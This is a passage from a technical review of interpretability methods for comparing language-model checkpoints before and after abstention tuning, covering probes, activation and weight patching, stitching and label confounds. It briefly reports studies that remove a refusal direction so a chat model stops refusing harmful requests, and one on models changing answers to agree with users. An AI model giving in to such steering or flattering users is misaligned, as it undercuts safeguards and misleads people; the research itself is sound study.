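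Measured angles also need a baseline. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them turned about as far under distillation as the direction for harmful requests. The angle also depends on the units. With raw activations, a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 for a single model depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. In a study of abstention tuning, a 30° turn in a knowledge-awareness signal would be little evidence that training had changed that signal in particular, unless unrelated directions had turned less.

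The small changes in AUC also don't prove that the frozen probes work as well as before. With only 450 prompts, the estimate for the distilled Llama model is uncertain enough that its AUC could have fallen by more than 0.03.

### Larger rotations under reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger rotation. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The test set had 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and the direction in each checkpoint was the average difference in activations between the two groups. The cosine between the two checkpoints' directions averaged 0.45 across layers (about 63°) and fell to 0.17 in one of the middle layers. Refit probes still had an AUC of 1.00.

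This shows that information can remain decodable after its direction changes, but Nabi did not test a frozen probe. The best refit probe on the trained checkpoint was 99.5% accurate, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 5.2. If the cosine formula held, a frozen probe would have an AUC of about 0.95 at the average cosine and 0.74 at the lowest. With a weaker distinction, the same change in direction would leave the AUC closer to chance. The true AUCs could be higher or lower, because the angles come from raw activations.

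The labels also have little to do with knowledge awareness. A classifier given only the words of each question reached an AUC of 0.991, so the probes may have detected little more than mathematical vocabulary.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause large rotations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined four checkpoints, one from each pretrained model, that were trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the pretrained models, and the direction for harmful requests hardly moved. Nabi did not train the mathematics checkpoint, so differences in its earlier history may have contributed to the rotation.

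Bottman and Oblomkov tested a frozen probe, which Nabi's study did not do, though they used a different model and task. The frozen probe's lowest AUC corresponds to about half the separation implied by the refit probe's accuracy, as a 60° rotation would predict. Even then, the frozen probe ranked most cases correctly. For reinforcement learning that rewards abstention, neither a high refit AUC nor a low cosine can replace testing the frozen probe.

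### Truth transfers better than refusal

Du and colleagues compared two directions that seem related to the two parts of abstention, assessing an answer and declining to give one. They studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished chat model. The training was general-purpose, and the refusals in it concerned harmful requests.

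To find a truthfulness direction, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The statements covered six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and they tested on each subject a probe trained on the other five. On the chat model, the pretrained model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own. On the supervised model, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points. Steering with the pretrained model's direction also changed the later models' true-or-false judgements about as well as steering with their own.

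They built a refusal direction in a similar way from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from a model's activations to suppress refusals of 100 harmful requests and added it to cause refusals of 100 harmless ones.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None (no change) | 98% | 0% |
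| Chat | Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Chat | Supervised model | 36% | 98% |
| Chat | Pretrained model | 95% | 8% |
| Supervised | None (no change) | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised | Supervised model | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised | Pretrained model | 99% | 85% |

The pretrained model's direction had almost no effect on the finished chat model. It transferred partly to the supervised model, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not change how often the model refused harmful ones.

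The chat model may still use the pretrained model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Tsatsos's frozen probe had an AUC of 0.925 on the same chat model, so the distinction was still present along a similar direction. The two experiments used different prompts and may have used different layers, but together they suggest that post-training keeps much of the information about a request and changes how that information leads to a refusal. Abstention tuning could similarly keep the base model's assessment of whether it knows an answer and add a largely new mechanism for declining.

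The inherited part may change somewhat during post-training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on cases where a model had changed its answer to agree with the user. Using a separate probe for each version of Llama 70B, they found an AUC of 0.74 in the pretrained version and 0.62 in the chat version. General post-training had moved the model's representations of these two kinds of falsehood further apart, although a probe trained on both could still detect both.

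Neither direction in Du and colleagues' study is a knowledge-awareness signal. A truthfulness direction separates true statements from false ones, and a model needs knowledge to recognise either. Suppose the score is +1 for statements the model knows to be true, −1 for those it knows to be false, and 0 for those it knows nothing about. If true and false statements are equally common, known statements average 0, the same as unknown ones, and the AUC for separating known from unknown is 0.5. The absolute value of the score would separate them, but a linear probe along that direction can't use it.

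The refusal direction has a different problem because safety refusals need not reflect a lack of knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may be able to explain it, and a model that can't answer a question about an obscure footballer has no safety reason to decline. So the fact that one direction transfers and the other doesn't gives only a hypothesis about abstention tuning. Testing it would require fitting a probe to questions that the base checkpoint can and cannot answer, then freezing the probe before abstention tuning begins.

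## Swapping activations between checkpoints

Cross-model patching moves activations from one checkpoint into the other to test whether the answer depends on them, which probes can't show. A researcher runs the same prompt through both checkpoints and records the activations of one, the donor. During the run of the other, the recipient, the researcher overwrites its activations at a chosen layer $\ell$ and a chosen set of token positions $P$:

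$$h^{\text{recipient}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{donor}}_{\ell,t} \qquad \text{for every } t \in P.$$

The recipient's own layers then compute the rest. When the tuned checkpoint is the donor, the experiment tests whether its activations are enough to produce the new behaviour in the base checkpoint. When the base checkpoint is the donor, the experiment tests whether the tuned checkpoint keeps the new behaviour without the changes training made to those activations.

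Model stitching joins the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other. Laubrock points out that this is the same as patching every position at layer $\ell$. Minder and colleagues started from such a stitch to build their hybrid of pretrained and chat Gemma.

An early example is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024), which studied entity tracking, the ability to follow what a text says about each thing it mentions. Cross-model patching showed that fine-tuning on mathematics had strengthened an entity-tracking mechanism already present in the base model, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. The study did not involve abstention, but patching should give a similar result if abstention tuning reuses an existing knowledge-awareness signal.

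### The recovery fraction

To compare patches, researchers can express each effect as a share of the gap between the two checkpoints:

$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}.$$

Each term is a score on the same test, and the hybrid is the recipient run with the donor's activations patched in. $R$ is 0 if the patch doesn't change the recipient's score and 1 if the hybrid scores the same as the donor.

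For abstention, $R$ depends heavily on which score is used. In the earlier example, tuning raised abstention on unknown questions from 20% to 60% and $d'$ from 0.80 to 1.53. Suppose a patch only shifts the base checkpoint's threshold, so that the checkpoint also abstains on 60% of unknown questions. Then $R$ is 1 if the score is the abstention rate on unknown questions, but 0 if the score is $d'$, which is still 0.80.

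The raw effect of a patch is hard to interpret without the donor model's own score. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations from a small chat model, the donor, into its pretrained version, one layer at a time, on 80 human-ranked pairs of responses. Patching layer 9 changed the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the other, by about 160 on average. This could be a full transfer or a large overshoot, depending on how far apart the two models were before patching.

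Patching a checkpoint with its own activations should not change its outputs, so this is a simple way to check the code. In Zhou's experiments, the patched outputs matched the originals exactly.

### Authorship judgments

Laubrock combined probes, stitching and patching to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it reads that information out. In the main task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The study does not concern abstention, which differs from this task because it depends on what the model has stored in its weights, while the evidence for authorship is all in the text.

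Laubrock compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each text's score was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock converted the AUC of these scores to $d'$, which is negative when human texts tend to score higher than AI texts.

On summaries of textbook chapters, the probes had a median $d'$ of 3.70, almost the highest value the test could measure. The models' answers were much worse, and post-training usually made them worse, lowering their $d'$ by an average of 0.34 across all models and three kinds of text. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected ordinary differences in vocabulary that no model used to judge authorship.

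For two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock could trace the change on the summaries to supervised fine-tuning. $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. Both models have 32 layers. Stitching the first 6 fine-tuned layers of OLMo 2 to the later base layers gave a $d'$ of −0.48, nearly the full drop. In Apertus, replacing the first 8 base layers with fine-tuned ones removed the base model's ability, and replacing the first 8 fine-tuned layers with base ones restored it. The relevant weight changes were therefore early in the network, not in a final step that turns a finished judgment into a word.

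Patching by token position gave a different kind of location. From layer 14 onwards, exchanging the activations of the text itself had no effect in either model. Exchanging those at the positions after the text, which held the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the difference. With the OLMo 2 base checkpoint as recipient and the fine-tuned one as donor, this patch gave a $d'$ of −0.50 at layer 12 and −0.59 at layer 14:

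$$R_{12} = \frac{-0.50 - (-0.12)}{-0.50 - (-0.12)} = 1.00, \qquad R_{14} = \frac{-0.59 - (-0.12)}{-0.50 - (-0.12)} = \frac{-0.47}{-0.38} = 1.24.$$

The hybrid at layer 14 scored lower than either real checkpoint. The fine-tuned model's later layers may partly compensate for its earlier changes, while the base model's later layers do not. Or the base layers may respond abnormally to activations they never receive in ordinary use. In either case, some of the effect comes from combining the two models, so $R$ does not measure the share of the original change that passes through those positions. The same problem could go undetected in a hybrid with an $R$ of 0.8.

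For OLMo 2, the excess is only 0.09 in $d'$. Chance could explain it, since the 95% interval for one of the model's stitched hybrids extended about 0.15 in each direction. The excess for Apertus is harder to attribute to chance. The same kind of patch at layer 12 took its base checkpoint from 0.43 to −0.48, while the fine-tuned checkpoint scored −0.04, giving an $R$ of 1.94.

### Checking whether a hybrid still works normally

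Laubrock found that the hybrid models still predicted ordinary text well, which rules out a general breakdown but not a disturbance specific to the task. The probability that a hybrid gives to the permitted answers is more informative. In Apertus, the two unmodified checkpoints gave the two answer words 68% and 83% of the probability. The hybrid with 8 fine-tuned layers below base layers gave them only 39%, so at least part of its low score may come from activations that the later layers could not process normally.

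Another control is to apply the same stitch to a task that training barely changed. Laubrock used affirmative statements of fact, and nearly all the hybrids scored within or very close to the range of the two original checkpoints. However, the models were good at this task but near chance at judging authorship, and near chance a slight disturbance can easily change the order of the texts. Laubrock acknowledges that a better control would be a task on which the models were near chance and training had changed nothing. For abstention, this could be a type of question on which both checkpoints are equally poor at telling known from unknown.

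### The same improvement in two places

Post-training improved the models' answers on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A probe at the last token of the prompt could separate true from false statements perfectly in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, before and after supervised fine-tuning. The $d'$ of the answers rose from 0.80 at the base checkpoint to 3.36 in OLMo 2, and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus.

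Patching shows that the change in OLMo 2 began before the readout, although the probe results alone suggest that training changed only the readout. The table gives the recovery fraction when Laubrock patched activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 checkpoint into the base checkpoint. Dashes mark combinations without a reported figure.

| Layer | Statement tokens | All tokens after the statement | Last token only |
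|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% | – |
| 12 | 82% | 37% | – |
| 14 | 67% | 52% | – |
| 16 | 33% | 97% | – |
| 20 | 0% | – | 89% |

At layer 12, the fine-tuned activations at the statement's tokens produced most of the improvement. Every later layer came from the base checkpoint, so those layers must already have been able to use the activations correctly. By layer 16, the information had mostly moved to the tokens after the statement, and by layer 20 it was at the last token. The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100% because two positions can carry overlapping information.

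In Apertus, the statement tokens never accounted for more than 23% of the improvement, while the tokens after the statement accounted for 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. So two models whose answers improved by about the same amount differed in where the improvement arose. In two Gemma 3 models, the statement tokens accounted for at most 19% and 45%, but the base checkpoints of those models rarely gave either permitted answer, so their results are less reliable.

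In these prompts, the question of whether the statement was true came before the statement, so fine-tuning might only have changed how the model processed a statement that followed such a question. Laubrock repeated the experiment with the statement first. OLMo 2's statement tokens still accounted for 75% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement even when no question precedes it.

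A patch shows where a difference is at a given layer, but not where it originated. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement have received information from it over 16 layers, and a patch at those tokens transfers all of it. Conversely, a patch at the statement tokens may fail because later tokens have already received information from the recipient's original activations. One could avoid both problems by replacing the statement's activations at every layer up to a chosen depth, but Laubrock did not do this.

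### What 2,000 labelled examples changed

To test whether training data can determine the direction of a readout change, Laubrock fine-tuned five versions of the OLMo 2 base checkpoint on 20,000 conversations from its original training mixture. For four of them, the training data also included about 2,000 judgments of German news articles. The authorship labels were correct for one version and random for another. The third version's data labelled formal texts as AI regardless of who wrote them, and the fourth's asked about the topic instead of the author. The table gives the $d'$ of the models' authorship judgments, averaged over three runs.

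| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Formal means AI | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgments of news and textbook summaries but made their judgments of chat messages worse than chance, probably because AI-written news and AI-written chat have different features. Laubrock fitted a probe to the base checkpoint's activations on news articles and applied it to the chat messages, where it also performed worse than chance ($d' = -0.44$). The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels,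 compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or short strings of characters predicted the answers less well, and the probe's relationship with the answers remained strong after Laubrock controlled for those classifiers.

Training had apparently connected the answer to information that the base checkpoint already contained. Frozen probes at the text positions also worked almost as well after training as before. They did much worse at the last token, which fits a changed readout, but training on random labels also made them worse there without teaching the model anything useful. A large change at the last token is therefore weak evidence that training has improved the readout.

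Abstention tuning could have a similar side effect. If the training questions are mostly about obscure people, tuning might connect "I don't know" to unfamiliar names, which would not help with hard questions about celebrities. Laubrock's experiment makes this plausible but provides no direct evidence for it. The experiment also doesn't explain the decline in authorship judgments after OLMo 2's original fine-tuning, because the version without added judgments did not reproduce it.

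### When the expected feature has no effect

A patch can also replace only some directions within an activation, such as those a probe has identified. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did this after fine-tuning pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on questions like "What month is four months after June?" Earlier research had found that the model represents the numbers in such questions as points on circles. Fine-tuning on correct answers made the circles more regular and raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. In a separate run, they trained the model only to make the circles for the starting month and the number of months more regular, without training on answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%.

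Todd and colleagues tested the most obvious explanation, the improved circles, by copying the fine-tuned model's values for them into the base model at layer 18. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 37.3%, a recovery fraction of about 0.03. A random set of directions of the same size did at least as well.

They then calculated the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most and patched only those. Accuracy rose to 65.5% with activations from the model trained on answers and to 68.9% with activations from the other model:

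$$\frac{65.5 - 36.3}{71.9 - 36.3} = 0.82, \qquad \frac{68.9 - 36.3}{73.3 - 36.3} = 0.88.$$

Todd and colleagues report these results as 91% and 94% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. A patch with no effect would still score about 50% on that measure, so the recovery fraction subtracts the recipient's score.

To find out what the 16 directions represented, the researchers replaced each prompt's values with the average for prompts with the same sum of starting month and number of months. Accuracy was still above 60%, compared with 38.5% and 22.2% when they used averages for prompts with the same number of months. Fine-tuning had therefore produced a clearer representation of the sum, mostly outside the circles the researchers had patched.

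The same could happen with abstention. A refit probe might find a clear direction for "unknown" in the tuned checkpoint, but transplanting it might have no effect because later layers use a different one. This result would not rule out a new signal. Patching the directions of greatest difference would be a better next test, but those directions could also encode the decision to decline. Any averages should therefore come from unknown questions that the tuned checkpoint still answers.

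### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch along selected directions can also have an effect for the wrong reason, as both Laubrock and Zhou acknowledge. Suppose known and unknown questions differ along direction $a$, which no later layer uses. A later layer does respond to an orthogonal direction $b$, but this pathway is dormant because $b$ has the value 0 on every question in both checkpoints.

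Let the donor have the value 1 along $a$ and the recipient 0. If the researcher patches along the combined direction $v = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, the recipient's activation changes by

$$\left[(h^{\text{donor}} - h^{\text{recipient}}) \cdot v\right] v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b).$$

The patch gives the recipient a value of 0.5 along $b$, which is a value that occurs in neither checkpoint, and the later layer responds to it. The result seems to show that the model uses $v$ to detect unknown questions, although the direction that distinguishes them from known questions has no effect.

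Replacing the whole activation is a useful control because it would set $b$ to the donor's true value of 0, and the effect would vanish. Todd and colleagues found that patching 64 directions instead of 16 raised accuracy further, to 71.3% and 73.0%, just below the fine-tuned models, which is consistent with a real effect. Whole activations can still be unlike those the recipient normally produces, so this control doesn't replace checks on the hybrid's general behaviour.

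### When early and late changes depend on each other

Zhou measured how far a change in a model's late layers depends on changes in its earlier ones. The experiment uses all four combinations of early and late layers from two checkpoints. If $Y(E, L)$ is the score with early layers from checkpoint $E$ and late layers from checkpoint $L$, the late layers have two effects, depending on what comes before them:

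$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(\text{base}, \text{tuned}) - Y(\text{base}, \text{base}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = Y(\text{tuned}, \text{tuned}) - Y(\text{tuned}, \text{base}).$$

The interaction is $C = \Delta_{\text{tuned}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. In the simplified model of abstention, where the score is $u \cdot h + b$, this becomes

$$C = (u_{\text{tuned}} - u_{\text{base}}) \cdot (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

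The interaction is zero if training changed only the activations or only the readout. If training adds both a new signal and a readout for it, neither change helps on its own, and the interaction accounts for the whole improvement.

For released models, Zhou found the first token at which two checkpoints would continue a text differently, then measured how strongly each hybrid preferred the tuned checkpoint's token. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers raised this preference on mathematics prompts by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after the fine-tuned ones, so they worked about as well with either. In five chat models, the average increase was 0.76 after the base models' early layers and 2.44 after the chat models' own, so about two thirds of the late layers' effect depended on the chat models' early layers.

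A controlled experiment showed that two models can learn the same responses but have different interactions. Zhou fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B models to answer in four formats. One version of each model was trained with ordinary instructions to use a format, and the other with meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". The target responses were identical. The interaction was 5.56 higher with the codes in Qwen and 4.18 higher in Llama, and it was higher in all six pairs of runs. A plausible explanation is that the early layers already encoded the meaning of the instructions but had to learn what the codes meant.

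If the tuned late layers greatly improve $d'$ for abstention even when they follow the base checkpoint's early layers, those early layers must already provide the information that the new readout needs. A large interaction is more ambiguous, because training may have created a new signal, but it may also have rotated an old one, copied it to another token or taught the early layers to interpret a new prompt format.

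Rotation can also leave the two checkpoints with incompatible coordinates, which is a practical problem for patching. Zhou tested for this by fitting a single rotation to align each pair's activations on half the prompts, then applying it to the other half. The average interaction hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615, so a general rotation was not responsible. A weak knowledge-awareness signal could still rotate by itself without much effect on the overall fit. If a patch and a frozen probe both fail but a refit probe works, the researcher should consider whether the signal has rotated before concluding that the recipient cannot use it.

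### Where a change is stored and where it takes effect

Activation patching can give credit to a component that training never changed. An attention head may behave differently only because earlier layers now send it different input. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, addressed this by transplanting weights. If a component with weights $\theta$ turns input $x$ into output $g_\theta(x)$, the two interventions on the base checkpoint insert different outputs:

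| Intervention | Output inserted in the base checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | $g_{\theta_{\text{tuned}}}(x_{\text{tuned}})$ |
| Weight patching | $g_{\theta_{\text{tuned}}}(x_{\text{base}})$ |

If training left the component's weights alone, weight patching has no effect, even if activation patching has a large one.

Sun and colleagues studied instruction following in three pairs of Llama models, each a pretrained model and its chat version. For each type of instruction, such as writing in capital letters, they found a direction representing it in the chat model's middle-to-late layers. They then measured how much of this representation each activation or weight patch restored in the pretrained model. For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers.

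Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the chat model's performance, but restoring them in the pretrained model helped only a little. Restoring the early neurons helped much more. This suggests that the neurons' weights stored much of the change and that the heads collected and passed on the result.

Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons fed into the heads and found that, on average, about 35% were among those that weight patching had identified. The two rankings are not fully independent, because both favour neurons whose weights training had changed in a useful direction. Weight patching also tests components one at a time, but disabling a small group of early neurons could cause a sudden failure that no single neuron explained. A study of abstention tuning would therefore need to transplant groups of components as well as single ones.

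### Locating the change after abstention tuning

For a question such as "Where was Wilson Brown born?", an abstention study would patch activations at the name, at the question's later words, and at the final position, from which the model answers. The patches at the name would cover every layer up to a chosen depth, so that later tokens couldn't attend to the recipient's original activations there. The table gives the results predicted for each kind of change. "Selective abstention" means more abstention with a higher $d'$.

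| Change from abstention tuning | Tuned name in base checkpoint | Base name in tuned checkpoint | Tuned final position in base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New readout of an existing signal at the name | No effect | Selective abstention remains | Selective abstention appears |
| New or stronger signal at the name, existing readout | Selective abstention appears | Selective abstention disappears | Selective abstention appears |
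| New signal at the name and new readout | No effect | Selective abstention disappears | Selective abstention appears |
| New signal in the question's later words | No effect | Selective abstention remains | Selective abstention appears |
| General shift towards abstaining | No effect | Extra abstention remains | More abstention on all questions |

The table assumes that the patch is late enough for the change to have reached the final position, and that the general shift arises after the name. Under those conditions, abstention after a patch at the final position is the easiest result to get and the least informative. Four of the five changes predict it, because the tuned checkpoint has already combined its knowledge with its decision by then.

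Patching the base checkpoint's activations at the name into the tuned checkpoint is more useful. If the tuned checkpoint still abstains selectively, its selective abstention doesn't depend on any change that training made at the name. If selective abstention disappears, the tuned readout depends on something that training changed there, which could be a new signal or an old one in a new direction. Applying the base checkpoint's frozen probe at the name would help distinguish these two possibilities.

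The patches at the name and the final position cannot distinguish a new readout of the name from a new signal in the question's later words. Patching the later words would show whether they carry the difference, but what they carry could be a copy of the signal at the name. Copying is more likely if probes on the base checkpoint can separate known from unknown questions at the name but not in the later words. If those probes fail in both places and a probe on the tuned checkpoint succeeds in the later words, that is stronger evidence of new information there.

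Weight patching could then test the copying explanation. The researcher would take the attention heads that read the name, transplant their weights from the abstention-trained checkpoint into the base checkpoint, and measure whether the old signal now reaches the later words.

All these tests need a graded score, such as the log-odds of "I don't know" against the model's best answer, because a pretrained base checkpoint may never abstain. Both responses must also be reasonably probable. Laubrock excluded models from the main comparisons if they gave the permitted answers a combined probability below 30%. In an abstention experiment, many pretrained models would probably fall below that threshold unless the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option.

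## Making the two checkpoints comparable: labels, wording and control training

Crosscoders, probes and patching all depend on labels that sort questions into known and unknown. A crosscoder is trained without labels, but researchers still need them to decide whether a latent is related to knowledge. If the labels are out of date, or if the known and unknown questions differ in wording, all three methods can lead to the same wrong conclusion, so agreement among them doesn't rule out these problems.

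### Which checkpoint decides what is known

Abstention studies usually label questions using the checkpoint from before abstention tuning. An and colleagues, who start from chat models, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before that tuning, and they judge the tuned checkpoint against that label. An and colleagues' scoring table doesn't include questions that the model got wrong before tuning and gets right afterwards. This is reasonable for grading a method, but a study of the model's internals can't assume that tuning left its knowledge unchanged.

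Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU that it already answered correctly and confidently. The training included no abstentions. Before training, the model gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 questions. Afterwards, that probability was higher on 3,571 of these 5,175 questions, or 69%. Abstention tuning with labels from the original model would therefore have taught it to decline many questions it was getting better at.

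The 69% overstates how many labels would flip, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as an improvement. The probability rose on only 1,169 of the roughly 9,000 questions that started at 0.5 or above. Training that merely made the model's probabilities less extreme would produce the same pattern.

Fine-tuning can also damage recall. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with their original answers and no abstentions. The share of other TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 66.8% to 55.0%. It declined about 7% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 59%. When the chat model was tuned to abstain instead, it answered 45.4% correctly. Much of that drop from 66.8% may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from learning to abstain.

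The next table shows how labels could flip in a set of 1,000 questions. The questions, labels and counts are illustrative.

| Example | Base checkpoint | Tuned checkpoint | Questions of this kind | Possible reason for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Michael Jordan born? | Known | Known | 440 | – |
| Who composed Nauru's national anthem? | Unknown | Unknown | 440 | – |
| Which river flows through Bamako? | Unknown | Known | 60 | Tuning taught the answer or made it easier to recall |
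| In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas? | Known | Unknown | 60 | Tuning damaged recall, or the first answer was a lucky guess |

Suppose a signal in the tuned checkpoint perfectly tracks what that checkpoint knows. The signal matches the base checkpoint's labels on only 440 of the 500 questions in each group, so its AUC is 0.88 with those labels and 1 with the tuned checkpoint's labels. A researcher who used only the base labels could wrongly conclude that tuning had weakened the signal.

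Scoring every question on both checkpoints is therefore safer. The scoring prompt has to require an answer, because an abstention doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

The sampling rule also affects which questions count as known. *REIN* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses from the current model and counts a question as known if at least one is correct. The paper notes that this estimate depends on the model, the number of samples and the sampling settings. If each of eight responses has a 10% chance of being correct, the question counts as known with probability $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$. An and colleagues also test a stricter rule, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Under that rule, the same question would count as unknown with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ and would otherwise almost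 always be dropped.

Some flips are only sampling noise. Scoring the base checkpoint twice, with fresh samples each time, shows how many labels change without any training. If 80 labels changed between the two runs, sampling noise would explain most of the 120 flips in the table.

The main comparison can then use the questions whose labels agree between the two checkpoints. These tend to be easier to classify because they lie farther from the boundary, so the AUC will be higher than for typical questions. The newly learned questions are worth analysing separately. If a probe's scores move towards "known" on them but not on questions that stay unknown, the wording is unlikely to be the cause, since it did not change.

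### What the wording gives away

A classifier given only the words of a question has no information about what the model has learned. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) trained such classifiers on weighted word counts and compared them with probes on six chat models, without fine-tuning the models. Two of its datasets, SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ), mix factual questions with ones nobody can answer, such as whether mathematics was invented or discovered. The word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on each, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. In both datasets, the answerable questions come from existing trivia collections and the unanswerable ones were written separately, so the two groups differ in style.

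Shi and colleagues also used KUQ to measure abstention after fine-tuning. Their model separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better on KUQ than on FalseQA, and the difference in style may be part of the reason.

Closely matched questions remove this vocabulary clue. The word-count classifier scored 0.24 on pairs of mathematics problems that differ by a small edit, probably because each test problem resembled a training problem with the opposite label. Probes on the models' activations still averaged 0.94 to 0.98 across the datasets. Kamiński and colleagues also removed the part of the activations that they could predict from word counts. The SelfAware probes' scores then fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92, which suggests that the probes had relied partly on vocabulary but had also detected something else.

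Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is the score available from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows. The probe's share of the gap is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg applied this to published probes on language models, setting the floor with word and character patterns and the ceiling at 1. None of these probes concerned abstention.

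| What the probe predicts | Accuracy from wording | Published probe accuracy | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | −0.24 to 0.27 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth of negated translations, after training on statements about cities | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

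When Garg trained and tested the wording classifier on the same set of true and false statements, it scored near chance on most sets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on statements comparing two numbers. A probe score of 0.97 is therefore strong evidence on most sets but nearly worthless on the number comparisons.

The floor depends only on the text, so it is the same for both checkpoints. For example, if the floor is 0.90 and a probe scores 0.92 on the base checkpoint and 0.96 on the tuned one, $U$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. That rise may not reflect new information beyond the wording, because the floor measures only what one simple classifier learned from the text. If the tuning data pairs "I don't know" with a recognisable style of question, tuning could make that style easier to read from the activations without improving the model's awareness of what it knows.

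A wording baseline can also rule out a weak signal. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, so abstaining there means staying silent. A probe predicting the decision of Qwen3-8B, a chat model, had an AUC of 0.664 before the model began to reason. A classifier given only the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference was within the spread of the results. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

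They also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels to measure how well a procedure scores when there is nothing to find. In a test with five categories, chance was 0.20 but the shuffled probes scored about 0.29, so a real probe had to beat 0.29. This control can't detect a wording problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and wording. Kamiński and colleagues' shuffled probes scored 0.47 to 0.52 on every dataset, including the two where word counts alone scored 0.94.

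The examples used to fit a probe also affect what it learns. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, fitted probes on two chat models to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They fitted one version of the probe on unanswerable examples that kept the unhelpful passage, and another on examples with that passage deleted. On new articles from SQuAD 2.0, keeping the passage raised the AUC from 0.923 to 0.947 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 in Gemma 2 9B. Likewise, a probe fitted on invented versus real names may be poor at separating known from unknown facts about real people.

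Itai and colleagues' matched questions about real and invented things remove differences in phrasing, but the names themselves still hint at which things are real. A stronger option is to assign the knowledge at random. Before the study, a researcher could teach the base checkpoint about invented people, giving a birthplace for a random half and an occupation for the rest, then ask for both facts about each person. Every name would be equally familiar, and the wording would not predict which answers the model knows. However, recently taught facts may not behave like facts from pretraining, and Shen and colleagues found that teaching invented facts can stop a chat model from abstaining.

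### Giving both checkpoints the same input

If the base checkpoint receives a prompt $x$ and the tuned checkpoint a different prompt $x'$, the difference between their activations has two parts:

$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x') - h_{\text{base}}(x) = \left[h_{\text{tuned}}(x') - h_{\text{tuned}}(x)\right] + \left[h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)\right].$$

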